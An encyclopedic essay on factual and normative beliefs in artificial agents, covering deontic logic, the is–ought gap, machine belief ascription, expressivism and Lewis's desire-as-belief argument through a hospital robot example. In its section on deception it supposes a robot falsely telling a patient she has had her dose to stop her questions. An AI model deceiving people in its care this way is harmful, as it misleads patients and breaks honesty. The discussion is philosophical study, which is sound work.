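# Factual and normative belief in artificial agents

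## What are factual and normative beliefs, and when does an artificial agent have them?

An artificial agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. Engineers, philosophers and ordinary users often describe such agents as having beliefs, which are of two kinds. An agent with a factual belief takes a proposition about how things are to be true or false, while an agent with a normative belief takes an act to be obligatory, forbidden or optional. People combine the two in almost every decision and seldom need to separate them. Someone has to supply a machine with both, and even perfect information doesn't prevent it from following a bad rule.

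Olson's computer science dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), counts robots that carry medication and lab samples among the artificial agents already at work. Suppose a robot delivering medicine on a hospital ward holds a factual belief, "this patient has had today's dose", and a normative belief, "no drug ought to be given against a refusal". The factual belief is true if a nurse gave the patient her pills this morning, and false if the nurse didn't and the chart is wrong. The morning's events don't make the normative belief true or false in the same way. If staff forced a patient to swallow her pills, they broke the rule without showing that it was false.

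### Belief, norm, and reports about norms

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude we have when we regard something as true, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini put it in *Belief* (2025). This attitude requires no reflection or doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most people believe that they have heads, though they rarely think about it. A belief, unlike a wish, is mistaken if it doesn't match the world. Someone who believes that a patient received a dose when they didn't has made a mistake, but merely wanting the patient to receive it would not be one.

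Olson defines a norm as an evaluative judgment of a behaviour, possibly in some context, and a normative belief as a particular agent's belief in a norm. He writes norms in the form D(b, c), where b is the behaviour, c is the context in which the norm applies, and D stands for a status such as obligatory (Obl), impermissible (Imp) or optional (Opt). The ward's rule then reads

Imp(give drug, patient refuses)

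and a subscript names the holder, so that Imp<sub>robot</sub>(give drug, patient refuses) means that the robot takes giving the drug to be impermissible when the patient refuses it. Philosophers dispute whether such a state is strictly a belief, and the name should not decide the matter.

The robot could also store a third sentence, "the nurses think refusals must be respected". Like the ward's rule, it contains "must" and concerns refusals, but it is about the nurses, and a questionnaire could show it to be false. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who did much to found deontic logic (the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission), called sentences of this type norm-propositions. In *Norms Language and Truth*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, he imagines telling someone "You may park your car in front of my house." The speaker may be giving permission, in which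 case, von Wright holds, the words are neither true nor false. Or the speaker may be informing a visitor about the local parking regulations. The statement is then true if such a regulation exists and false if it doesn't, and whether a norm exists is a question of fact.

If a nurse tells the robot "you may leave the tray outside room 14", the wording does not show whether she is granting permission or reporting ward policy. A robot that takes her words as a report should be ready to check them against the policy. If she was granting permission, there is no policy to check, though she may lack the authority to grant it. Von Wright allows that a speaker can do both at once, but insists that the two uses remain logically distinct. He is surer that prescriptions (commands, permissions and prohibitions given by some authority) are neither true nor false than that the same holds for norms in general.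 He expressly leaves open whether moral principles can be true or false, so his chapter does not settle that question for the rule about refusals if the rule is a moral principle and not just a hospital regulation.

A normative belief is easy to confuse with a norm-proposition, which states only that a norm exists. *On Normative Practical Reasoning* points out that a sentence expressing a normative belief can also be read as pure description. For example, "it is A's duty to make the hut habitable" can mean just that there is a norm to that effect, and someone who says it in that sense need not accept the norm. Olson illustrates why this matters by contrasting descriptive ethics, the study of which norms people hold, with prescriptive ethics, which argues for norms. Descriptive ethics may report that Nazis believed Jewish people should be enslaved, while prescriptive ethics says not to enslave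 others. It would be disastrous if a machine learned the report and adopted the Nazis' norm as its own.

Much of what a machine learns about ethics is therefore factual. Suppose Olson's program hears a cook named Karli say "do not help me cook" and stores Imp<sub>Karli</sub>(help cook, …). This is a factual belief about Karli, which could be wrong, even though the entry has the form of a norm. The program gains a normative belief of its own only if it adopts her norm, which Olson treats as a further step with its own safeguards.

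In *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, Risto Hilpinen rejects von Wright's two-way split and proposes that a single normative proposition serves both uses. The utterance makes the proposition true when someone with the right standing issues it, and the norm system it refers to makes it true when someone else asserts it. On this account, norms and propositions about norms don't need separate logics. The robot would still have to know whether the nurse was making the rule or reporting it.

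### The is–ought gap

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morals move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Later readers drew from this remark the thesis known as the is–ought gap, which holds that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. Formally, if F is a consistent set of factual propositions and N is any norm, then F ⊬ N, meaning that N cannot be derived from F. Any valid argument for N from consistent premises must therefore include at least one norm among them.

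The robot outside room 14 might hold the following list.

- The doctor prescribed one dose a day.
- The patient has not had today's dose.
- The pills are in the cup.
- The patient has said no.
- Nine of the ten nurses on the ward think refusals must be respected.

Every line is factual, including the one about the nurses. However many facts we added, such as the patient's blood pressure or the odds of a relapse, the list would still contain no instruction to go in or to move on. Suppose we add the norm Imp(give drug, patient refuses). Its context matches a fact on the list, so the robot can derive Imp(give drug), and it moves on. If we instead add the norm that every prescribed dose ought to be given, the robot goes into the room on the same facts.

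The step from a conditional norm and a fact to a plain "ought" or "must not" is factual detachment:

c ∧ Obl(b, c) ⇒ Obl(b)

Some logicians prefer deontic detachment, under which a norm applies only if its context is itself obligatory. Olson chooses factual detachment as closer to intuition and to psychological findings. In one experiment, a picture of a library and the goal of visiting it were enough to bring the norm of silence to mind. Another reason is that no patient in the hospital example is obliged to refuse her medicine, so under deontic detachment alone, the prohibition on overriding refusals would never apply.

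Sentences with "ought" can also state facts about means and ends. Von Wright's example is "if the hut is to be habitable it ought to be heated", which states a necessary connection in nature. "If the patient is to recover she ought to take the drug" works the same way. A robot could learn this from pharmacology and still have no instruction to secure her recovery, let alone to do so if she refuses the drug.

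The thesis that facts alone never entail a norm needs careful wording, because ordinary logic allows easy ways around it. "The patient has had today's dose" entails "either she has had today's dose or no drug ought to be given against a refusal", since an either-or sentence is true whenever one half is. The logician Arthur Prior built a dilemma from such cases. If the either-or sentence counts as normative, a fact has entailed something normative. If it counts as factual, then it and the supposition that she has not had the dose are two factual premises that together entail the rule about refusals. A common defence grants that the sentence is partly normative and narrows the thesis to the claim that facts alone never entail a norm that guides anyone. If the rule about refusals were replaced by "every drug ought to be forced on every patient", the inference from the fact about the dose would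 be just as valid, which is a good sign that it guides nobody.

John Searle gives a less artificial counterexample, in which Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars and therefore ought to pay him five dollars. The premise looks factual and the conclusion is normative. The usual reply is that the argument relies on an unstated norm that promises bind. Whoever is right, a robot can store "the ward manager promised this patient that nobody would force her" and do nothing about it until some rule or line of code makes promises affect what it does.

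### What it takes for a machine to believe something

So far we have described the robot as "holding" things, but we have not explained what must be true of a machine before we can rightly say it believes that the patient has had her dose.

The simplest answer is that a belief is a stored representation, but philosophers who take this view add that the representation must be ready for use in drawing inferences and working out how to reach a goal. A robot that gives out pills, for example, might have a database in which the field for today's dose in room 14 reads "yes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar robot, which stores a machine-language sentence meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. Storage alone is not enough. Suppose the pill robot also writes an audit log that its planning software never reads. If the log has "dose given" and the robot goes on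 offering the pills, it would be odd to say that the robot believes the log.

Others start from behaviour. On their view, the robot believes that the dose was given if it is disposed to act as though it was, for example by skipping room 14, answering "yes" when a nurse asks, and flagging a conflict if the pills turn up under the pillow. Its internal workings are secondary. Philosophers have objected since the 1950s that a belief produces behaviour only together with other states. People who expect rain take umbrellas only if they mind getting wet. Similarly, the robot may skip room 14 because it believes the dose was given, or because it believes that the patient refused and that refusals should be respected.

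Interpretationists reply that one should ascribe beliefs and desires together. On Daniel Dennett's version, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well, when predicting it from its physics or design would be too complicated. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, was more liberal still. He ascribed three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat ("the room is too cold", "the room is too hot", "the room is OK") and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand thermostats, but thought them legitimate and useful for diagnosis. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve. He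 also suggested treating some of a machine's beliefs, those of the form "it would be good if …", as goals. This comes close to ascribing normative beliefs to machines, though "good" is weaker than "obligatory".

Many readers take the thermostat example as a reason to set stricter conditions for belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions of interpretationism would attribute beliefs to thermometers, and that one remedy is to add background conditions that a system must also meet to have beliefs. It still concludes that every viable behavioural or interpretationist theory predicts that language agents have beliefs.

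A stricter approach combines storage and behaviour. It requires an internal representation that functions as a belief, meaning that evidence produces it, it combines with other states, and it shapes what the system does. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, take no firm position on how to ascribe beliefs, but they expect that the beliefs a good method ascribes should predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently and correspond naturally to the computations that cause the behaviour. An engineer can easily check both conditions in a database robot. A robot that runs on a large language model has no database row for room 14 that an engineer could inspect, and the stored entry, the disposition and the inner representation can give different answers about what it believes.

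### The case against saying "belief"

Sceptics have a good reason not to attribute beliefs to language models in particular. A belief is supposed to be a fairly stable state that explains many different actions, and a model's answers may not come from any such state. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) sets out the objection that the same model may answer inconsistently when the prompt or the user changes, and may be no more than a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability. If the robot tells the nurse that the patient has had her dose and tells the patient that she hasn't, with no new information in between, saying that the robot believes she has had it explains neither answer.

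An older and more general worry is that talk of belief is dispensable. McCarthy himself pointed out that anyone with a program's complete listing can find out what it will do by simulating it, without any concept of belief. He answered that the listing seldom helps in practice, since the program's present state may be hidden and the simulation may run a billion times too slowly. Eliminativist philosophers go further and expect a mature science to drop beliefs for humans too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is generally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to machines risks anthropomorphism, but uses the notion anyway because deception, intention and agency all depend on it.

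The objection about inconsistency is largely empirical, and Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested it in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the hidden werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. For each case, they made 16 different requests. Some were for a probability and others for a decision or a bet, and some were equivalent despite their different wording (acting above a 33% probability, counting a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, accepting a bet at 2:1). Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single degree of belief between 0 and 1 had to account for all the answers, and tested whether the degree of belief inferred from some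 answers would predict the rest.

For the most capable models, predictions based on a single hidden number put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. So the charge of incoherence is plausible for weak models and much less so for strong ones, at least for questions like these. The experiment also bears on whether a belief belongs to a model or to one running copy of it. When a model reasons at length before answering, its inferred belief shifts along the way, so one copy may believe something that another copy of the same model does not.

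Smolin and Wilder's results meet nearly all of an interpretationist's requirements for belief. They would not satisfy someone who thinks belief requires an inner representation, because Smolin and Wilder used only the models' outputs to infer the number that predicts the models' judgments. The study also tested only factual judgments. The models had to judge whether a patient has kidney disease, but never whether anyone may test her against her will. A single number that predicts the factual judgments is not evidence of a stable state behind normative ones.

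### Two practical questions

Separating a machine's factual beliefs from its normative ones may help builders who need it to follow ethical rules. If a hospital robot forces a drug on a patient, the hospital will want to know whether the robot missed the refusal or lacked the rule against overriding it, because a better microphone would fix only the first problem.

The other question is what counts as deception. On the standard definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not hold true, and formal versions need some account of what it means for a machine to hold something true. A robot fits this definition if it tells the patient "you have had your dose" to stop her questions, when its own records show otherwise. It is less clear whether the robot deceives her if it says "you ought to accept this drug" while its own rule is to respect refusals. Evans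 and colleagues distinguish honesty, asserting only what one believes, from truthfulness, asserting only what is true. They prefer to hold machines to truthfulness, because people can check a statement against the world without finding out what the machine believes. This works for the claim about the dose, which can be checked against a chart or with witnesses. But no chart shows whether the patient ought to accept the drug, and if normative claims are neither true nor false, the robot's statement can be checked only against what the robot itself accepts.

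## Is a normative belief the same kind of state as a factual belief?

A nurse who doubts the robot's claim "you ought to accept this drug" can compare it with the robot's own rules. Whether she can check it against anything else depends on what kind of state a normative belief is. Cognitivists hold that the belief that stealing is wrong is the same type of mental state as the belief that the planet is warming, since both aim to represent the world accurately (Beddor 2022, *Noncognitivism Without Expressivism*). Expressivists hold that a normative judgment expresses a plan, an attitude or the acceptance of a norm, and does not describe the world. Cognitivism doesn't guarantee that any normative belief is true. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that ordinary moral judgments are beliefs and that all of them are false.

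### Why it looks like a belief

The sentence "forcing pills on a patient is wrong" behaves in almost every way like "the patient is asleep". Speakers can negate it, put it after "if" or "I wonder whether", and join it to a factual sentence with "or". They can't do this with a command ("if don't force pills, then …" is not English). Nurses who disagree about it offer reasons, catch each other in contradictions and sometimes change their minds, and a nurse who agrees may say "that's true". It also works as a premise:

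- If forcing pills on a patient is wrong, telling the robot to force them is wrong.
- Forcing pills on a patient is wrong.
- So telling the robot to force them is wrong.

In a valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If the premises here are beliefs that can be true, the argument's validity needs no special explanation.

People also treat their normative judgments as fallible. A nurse who once tied restless patients to their beds may now say she was wrong to think it acceptable, and she doesn't mean only that her habits have changed. Schroeter and Schroeter (2005), in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, count this fallibility among the core commitments of moral realism, since realists hold that judging an action to be right doesn't make it right. A plan can be unwise or impossible to carry out, but it is harder to say what it would have to get wrong to be mistaken.

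### Why it looks like a plan

Normative judgments move people to act. A nurse who concludes that she ought to go back to room 14 normally goes, and if she stays in her chair we expect an explanation. Her belief that the patient in room 14 is awake has no such link with action, because what she does about it depends on what she wants. The expressivist Allan Gibbard thinks the link is part of the meaning of normative judgments, so that "this is truly the best thing we can do, but I don't favor it" sounds incoherent in roughly the way "he is a bachelor, but he is married" does. Schroeter and Schroeter reply that he overstates the link when he identifies judging an act right with planning to do it. People often judge that they ought to do something but don't plan to do it, which is usually called weakness of will.

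Observation doesn't seem to settle normative questions either. Suppose a doctor and a nurse agree on all the facts about a patient with dementia, including a drug's effects and what he would say if asked, but disagree about whether to hide the drug in his food. No further test would resolve their disagreement. G. E. Moore made a related point about definitions. Someone who knows that an act would maximise wellbeing can still sensibly ask whether it ought to be done, which would be odd if "ought to be done" just meant "maximises wellbeing". Expressivists can explain why the question stays open, since no description of an act amounts to a decision to do it. Cognitivists can answer that observation doesn't settle much of mathematics either, and that two expressions can differ in meaning and still pick out the same property, as "water" and "H2O" do.

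Yalcin's *Expressivism by force* (2016) collects some early statements of the view. Rudolf Carnap thought that "killing is evil" was a command in misleading grammatical form. W. H. F. Barnes compared "A is good" to shouting "Oh!" in pain, not to stating that one is in pain. Charles Stevenson said that telling a man he oughtn't to steal is an attempt to get him to disapprove of stealing.

These remarks rest on an idea that philosophers now call direction of fit. When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief has to change, but when the world doesn't match a plan, the planner has to act to make it match. Suppose the ward's stock record and its order form both list twenty boxes of gauze (the example adapts one of Elizabeth Anscombe's about a shopping list). If the cupboard holds nineteen, the nurse corrects the stock record. If the supplier delivers nineteen, she leaves the order form alone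 and asks for another box.

Normative beliefs seem to work like an order form, which we don't change when the wrong goods arrive. When staff break the rule against forcing pills on people who refuse them, we keep the rule. But cognitivists can reasonably answer that the rule was never a prediction that staff would comply. It would have to match whether forcing pills is wrong, and people who decide that they misjudged this do change the rule. Direction of fit therefore leaves a narrower question, whether there is anything besides people's conduct for a normative belief to match.

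### Gibbard's pairs

Expressivists need to explain how a plan-like state can exist alongside factual beliefs and combine with them in reasoning. Philosophers often represent a factual belief state as the set of possible worlds compatible with what the agent believes, which shrinks as the agent learns. Gibbard extends this model by representing a state of mind as a set of pairs, each made of a possible world and a complete system of norms. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he replaces the system of norms with a "hyperplan", which covers every conceivable occasion for choice and forbids or permits each alternative.

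Suppose a patient may or may not be in pain, and there are two rulebooks, one that requires staff to relieve pain and one that makes relief optional. Pairing each possible state of the patient with each rulebook gives four pairs. An agent with no view on whether the patient is in pain or which rulebook to accept leaves all four open. When the agent accepts a sentence, it rules out the pairs in which that sentence does not hold.

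| Pair | "He is in pain" | "Pain ought to be relieved" | "Either he is not in pain or we ought to treat him" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In pain, relief required | stays | stays | stays |
| In pain, relief optional | stays | goes | goes |
| Not in pain, relief required | goes | stays | stays |
| Not in pain, relief optional | goes | goes | stays |

The content of a belief can be represented by which pairs of a possible world and a set of norms it rules out. "He is in pain" rules out pairs by their world, whatever their norms, while "Pain ought to be relieved" rules them out by their norms, whatever their world. "Either he is not in pain or somebody ought to do something about it" rules out only the pair in which he is in pain and nobody need do anything about it.

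A set of world-rulebook pairs is a product if we can rebuild it by combining every world on one list with every rulebook on another. The set left after "he is in pain" is a product of one world and two rulebooks. The three pairs left after the either-or sentence are not a product. Both worlds and both rulebooks still occur among them, so combining the two lists would bring back the pair that the sentence ruled out. An agent that keeps its factual beliefs in one list and its norms in another therefore can't represent this state.

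A robot can easily end up in such a state. Suppose a chart note reads "in pain, no treatment required". A consultant whom the robot trusts on both medicine and ethics says "that can't be right" and leaves without saying which half is wrong. The robot should now believe only the either-or sentence. If it later learns that the patient is in pain, it should conclude that staff ought to treat him. If it learns that he isn't, it should remain undecided about the rulebooks.

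An engineer might hope to store the consultant's remark as a conditional norm, Obl(treat, pain). But that would say too much. A standing rule that staff must treat pain strikes out the permissive rulebook in both worlds, including the one where this patient is comfortable, and the consultant said nothing so general. (Logics of obligation that allow factual and normative formulas in one sentence can state the weaker claim directly.)

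The pairs also illustrate the is–ought gap. A factual sentence removes a world together with all of its rulebooks, so every rulebook survives as long as one world does, and no consistent set of facts can rule out a rulebook. Arthur Prior's dilemma assumed that a sentence joining a factual claim and a normative claim with "or" must itself be factual or normative. In terms of pairs it is neither, because whether a pair survives depends on both its world and its rulebook. Both points assume that every rulebook can initially go with every world, which someone who thinks certain facts guarantee certain obligations would reject. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, offer a reason to keep the assumption anyway. They argue that we don't generally know which normative theory is correct, so for all we know any of several could hold given the same facts.

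Bradley and List use nearly the same pairs as Gibbard, but their second component is all the normative facts, such as facts about what ought to be done. Cognitivists can therefore use the pairs just as well as expressivists can. Using them leaves open whether the second component stands for a plan or for a further way the world might be.

### The Frege–Geach problem

Expressivists need the pairs more than cognitivists do because of the Frege–Geach problem, which Peter Geach and John Searle pressed in the 1960s. It is also named after Gottlob Frege, who separated the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it. Suppose "wrong" gets its meaning from the act of condemning, as some early expressivists seemed to suggest. Then a nurse who says "forcing pills on a patient is wrong" condemns forcing pills. But a nurse who says "if forcing pills on a patient is wrong, telling the robot to force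 them is wrong" condemns nothing, and she could say it while thinking that forcing pills is fine. "Wrong" would therefore mean something different in the two premises. The argument from them to "telling the robot to force them is wrong" would then equivocate, like "the bank has money, the river has a bank, so the river has money".

Yalcin traces the problem to a mismatch between speech acts and meanings. A sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its words and how they combine, which is why people understand sentences they have never heard before. But a speech act such as condemning belongs to a whole utterance, so the word "wrong" does not contribute an act of condemnation that "if" could combine with something else. Yalcin is equally pessimistic about expressivists who assign an attitude to each sentence and try to build complex attitudes out of simple ones.

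Using pairs makes such a construction unnecessary, because every declarative sentence gets the same type of meaning, a set of pairs, whether it is factual, normative or mixed. "Not" takes the pairs outside the set, "and" takes the overlap of two sets, and "or" combines them. We can then use the table to check an argument. The either-or sentence leaves three pairs. "He is in pain" removes two of these, leaving only the pair in which he is in pain and relief is required. "We ought to treat him" holds there, so it follows, without anyone having to command or condemn anything in the premises.

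Yalcin compares normative sentences with the open sentences of elementary logic. "x is a nurse" is true or false only once we have chosen whom x stands for, whereas "every patient has a nurse" needs no such choice. Logicians combine the two types freely, and nobody thinks this raises a Frege–Geach problem. Similarly, on Yalcin's view, a sentence is normative if its truth varies with the choice of rulebook. The view is expressivist because Yalcin also claims that, in conversation, normative sentences change what the speakers jointly treat as the thing to do as well as what they treat as true.

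The expressivist still has to explain why conflicting normative judgments are inconsistent. "Staff ought to treat him" and "it is not the case that staff ought to treat him" together leave no possible pair of world and rulebook, since no rulebook both requires treatment and permits withholding it. Ayars (2022) gives this account in *Deciding for Others*. It depends on the model including permission, because if a state could only favour or oppose treatment, we could not distinguish "not required to treat" from "required not to treat". But the model doesn't explain why someone who makes both judgments has gone wrong, since conflicting attitudes, such as mixed feelings, are not always irrational. Schroeter and Schroeter explain that Gibbard relies here on a feature of plans. One can both like and dislike the idea of courting someone, but planning to court her commits one to not planning the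 opposite. It is disputed whether this is enough, and Ayars grants that expressivists need a separate account of what it is for two states of mind to disagree.

Yalcin also notes that the pairs show only that a language could work as expressivists say. To show that English works this way, one would have to use hyperplans to derive the meanings of sentences such as "John thinks that he ought to pack" from their parts, and he points out that Gibbard never attempts this. Grammar therefore still gives cognitivists some advantage, though a smaller one.

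### What would make the second component a plan?

Philip Pettit thinks expressivists are committed to the view that calling something good involves an ordinary belief, though one about the speaker. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) summarises an argument he developed with Frank Jackson. Expressivists say that people voluntarily and by convention use "good" to express approval. To use the word this way, speakers have to register that they approve, which means believing that they do. So a nurse calls an act good when she believes that she approves of it and thinks the occasion is right for communicating this. Her sentence is then very hard to distinguish from a report that she approves, which is true or false. If the doctor calls the act bad, on this account he reports his own disapproval, and both reports can be true.

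The natural reply is that the same reasoning would make every assertion a report about the speaker's own mind. Someone who says "it's raining" normally believes that she believes it's raining, but she is still talking about the weather. Similarly, an expressivist can accept that speakers are aware of their attitudes without accepting that they are describing them. But this reply works only if having a normative belief is different from believing that one has a certain attitude.

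Beddor describes a case in which an agent's desires differ from her beliefs about them. The only thing Ana wants for its own sake is to promote wellbeing. Her psychoanalyst tells her that she cares only about amassing possessions, and she believes it. She then sees a child drowning in a pond. She could easily save the child but would ruin her clothes. If her normative beliefs were beliefs about her desires, she would believe that she ought to let the child drown. If they consist in her actual desires, she believes that she ought to save the child, and we would expect her to do it. Beddor thinks noncognitivists are committed to the second description. He combines this account of normative belief with an ordinary descriptive account of normative language, so that normative sentences represent the world but the mental states behind them are desire-like. He thinks this lets him avoid the Frege–Geach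 problem altogether.

Yalcin asks the more general question of what makes it correct to model an agent with one set of pairs rather than another. Some philosophers suspect that Gibbard's account is circular, because he explains hyperplans by describing an agent who has decided everything, and then uses hyperplans to explain what it is to have decided something. Yalcin responds partly by building hyperplans from materials that philosophers already use for belief. He treats an option as the set of possible situations in which someone takes it, and a hyperplan as a function that takes a set of available options and returns the permitted ones.

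The rest of his answer is functionalist, meaning that what a state does determines what state it is. David Lewis had said something similar about factual belief and desire. Roughly, an agent believes B and desires D if it is disposed to act in ways that would bring about D if B were true. Yalcin adds planning as a third state with its own role:

- Agents are disposed to act in ways that would conform to their plans if their factual beliefs were true.
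- Where the plans permit several options, agents tend to choose the one that best serves their desires.
- Where they have no plan for the situation, they act on beliefs and desires alone.

By this test, the hospital robot holds the rule against overriding refusals as a normative belief if the rule keeps it from giving the drug whenever it believes the patient has refused, even when another goal would favour giving it. A stored copy of the rule that has no effect would not count, just as the unread audit log did not.

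Gibbard wanted expressivists to explain why states of mind are inconsistent without appealing to the consistency of their contents. Yalcin gives up that aim and holds that states of mind are inconsistent because their contents are, just as with ordinary beliefs. This narrows the dispute with the cognitivist to whether the content is always a way the world might be. Yalcin accepts calling planning states cognitive if that only means that they are about something, but not if it means that they are factual beliefs.

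This defence may be too permissive. Schroeter and Schroeter imagine Andy, whose only basic plan is to clasp hands as much as possible and who uses the word "zing" to express his plans. On Gibbard's account, "zing" means the same as "is the right thing to do". The same would be true of a word that a delivery robot used to express its plans, even if it planned only to empty its tray. If right acts turn out to be those that promote human flourishing, Gibbard has to say that "zing" picks out this property too, although nothing in how Andy uses the word suggests this. Schroeter and Schroeter think it more natural to say that "zing" picks out maximal hand-clasping. They conclude that Gibbard fails to show that an expressivist can accept realism, because realists require everyone competent with a normative term to be talking about the same property.

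Judgments about other people cause a different problem. "I ought to leave" may well be a plan to leave, but the judgment that Mary should leave her marriage can't be a plan for me to leave mine. Gibbard treats it as a plan for what to do if one were Mary, in her exact circumstances. Ayars objects that this doesn't explain how people disagree about Mary. If you say she should leave and I deny it, we each have a plan only for ourselves in her position, and the two plans conflict no more than "I'm happy" conflicts with someone else's "I'm not". Ayars proposes that the judgment is a decision on Mary's behalf that she leave, much like the decisions people make for others who have delegated a choice to them.

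Shea's *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack* presents a problem for Ayars's version. Bob has promised to visit his great-aunt, who may have only one visitor this weekend, but his sister Ann knows he has booked a getaway instead. Ann can coherently think that Bob should visit, that he won't, and that she should therefore go herself, but she can't coherently decide that both of them visit. This is hard to explain if normative judgments are decisions. Gibbard's version avoids this problem, because a plan for being Bob and a plan for being Ann never apply together. But it has trouble when both judgments are about the same person. Claire should visit her uncle in hospital, but she always gets distracted by the spa next door, so perhaps she should stay at home and phone him. She can't do both. Moral philosophers disagree about whether she ought to do each, and Shea objects that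 a theory of what normative judgments are shouldn't make one side of that disagreement incoherent.

### Could a belief do the work of a desire?

The difficulty for cognitivists is to explain why normative beliefs move people to act. The simplest explanation, following David Hume, is that beliefs and desires are separate, so a belief that one ought to help moves only people who also want to do what they ought. A bolder explanation is that the belief is enough, because thinking something good is the same as wanting it, or at least rationally requires wanting it. Lewis argued in "Desire as Belief" (1988), and again in 1996, that this bolder view conflicts with the standard theory of how rational agents change their minds.

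Let C(A) be an agent's credence in a proposition A, and V(A) how much the agent desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write A° for the proposition that A is good. Suppose the robot comes on duty not knowing whether the night shift gave a patient a sedative, and not knowing whether this would be good. Let A be "the night shift gave him the sedative". Bradley and List's short form of the argument goes as follows.

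1. **Desire as belief.** The agent desires A exactly as much as it believes A to be good, V(A) = C(A°), and this stays true whatever the agent learns.

2. **Invariance.** Learning that A is true does not change how much the agent desires A. One reason for thinking so is that V(A) is an average over the ways in which A could come true, weighted by how likely each is given A, that is, V(A) = Σ V(w)C(w | A). An agent that learns A has no reason to change those weights.

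3. **Independence.** On learning A, the agent's credence in A° becomes C(A° | A). By step 1 this is its new desire for A. By step 2 the new desire equals the old one, which was C(A°). So C(A° | A) = C(A°), which means that whether A is true has no bearing on whether A is good.

4. **The conflict.** Ordinary learning can destroy this independence. Suppose the robot starts with credence ¼ in each of the four combinations of given or not given and good or not good. It then learns from the consultant that it is not the case that they gave the sedative and that giving it was good. One combination drops out and the other three rise to ⅓. Now C(A°) = ⅓, but C(A° | A) = 0.

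The robot therefore desires to degree ⅓ that the night shift gave the sedative. If it learns that they did, its desire should drop to 0 according to step 1 and stay at ⅓ according to step 2. The same argument works for almost any starting credences, as long as the robot is uncertain about both A and A°.

Lewis's original proof in 1988 used a more general rule for updating, due to Richard Jeffrey, which covers evidence that makes something more likely without making it certain. Suppose a glimpse of the chart shifts the robot's credence in some proposition E to x. Its credence in A° then changes along a straight line as x varies. Its desire for A is an average over the ways A could be true, and because the evidence also changes how likely A itself is, the formula has x in the denominator:

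C<sub>new</sub>(A°) = x·C(A° | E) + (1 − x)·C(A° | ¬E)

V<sub>new</sub>(A) = [x·C(A | E)·V(A∧E) + (1 − x)·C(A | ¬E)·V(A∧¬E)] / [x·C(A | E) + (1 − x)·C(A | ¬E)]

Except in trivial cases, how strongly an agent desires x and how strongly it believes that x is good can't stay equal for every x. As Hájek and Pettit put it, an agent that always kept them equal would be unable to change its mind in the normal way.

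One reply gives up step 1 and makes the credence conditional, V(A) = C(A° | A), so that the agent desires A to the degree that it expects A to be good if A is true. Huw Price, who defended the thesis against Lewis in 1989, usually gets the credit for this. Conditioning on A a second time changes nothing, so invariance holds automatically and step 3 no longer follows. The revision also seems right about desire. How much the robot should want the sedative to have been given depends on whether it would be good in the situations where someone gave it. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) argued that both sides should accept something close to this, that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. This thesis is consistent with decision theory and allows goodness to come in degrees, whereas in Lewis's version a thing is simply good or not.

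Other critics have challenged invariance. According to *Desire, expectation, and invariance*, it conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory that Lewis assumed. Jeffrey's usual convention gives a desirability of zero to anything already certain, because it would be no news, so learning A would normally change V(A). The paper then refutes, without assuming invariance, every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness, so rejecting Lewis's premise doesn't save the thesis he attacked. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, also considers Lewis's argument unsound, and claims to refute one of its assumptions using only principles that Lewis accepted.

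Hájek and Pettit question Lewis's assumption that "A is good" expresses the same proposition, A°, whatever the agent's state of mind, though they don't dispute his mathematics. On some theories, "good" means roughly "in line with my standards". Changing the agent's credences and desires may then change which proposition the sentence expresses, and the equation could keep holding with a new A° each time. Lewis foresaw this move and thought it too easy, since one can nearly always find some proposition whose credence matches a given desire. Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy victory is still a victory, and that established theories already tie evaluative words to the agent's state. Some consequentialists, for example, think the right act is the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own lights. The move raises the same problem that Pettit's argument threatened to raise for expressivists,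 because when two nurses disagree about what is good, each may be talking about her own standards. Hájek and Pettit don't consider this decisive, since people who assume that their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that someone is mistaken.

None of these replies shows that normative beliefs are desires. A cognitivist who thinks that a normative belief motivates only with the help of a separate desire can accept Lewis's result. *Desire, expectation, and invariance* points out that a Humean could accept the desire-as-belief equation, so the theorem is better read as a limit on what rationality can demand of an agent with opinions about value than as settling whether Hume was right.

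Bradley and List reply using the pairs of worlds and evaluative states. They call a proposition purely non-evaluative if it restricts the worlds and leaves every evaluative state open, and purely evaluative if it restricts the evaluative states and leaves every world open. Suppose the agent's credence in each pair is the credence in its world multiplied by the credence in its evaluative state. Then learning a purely non-evaluative proposition never changes the agent's credence in a purely evaluative one. If "A is good" is also purely evaluative whenever A is purely non-evaluative, steps 1 to 3 are all true, and they stay true however many purely non-evaluative propositions the agent learns.

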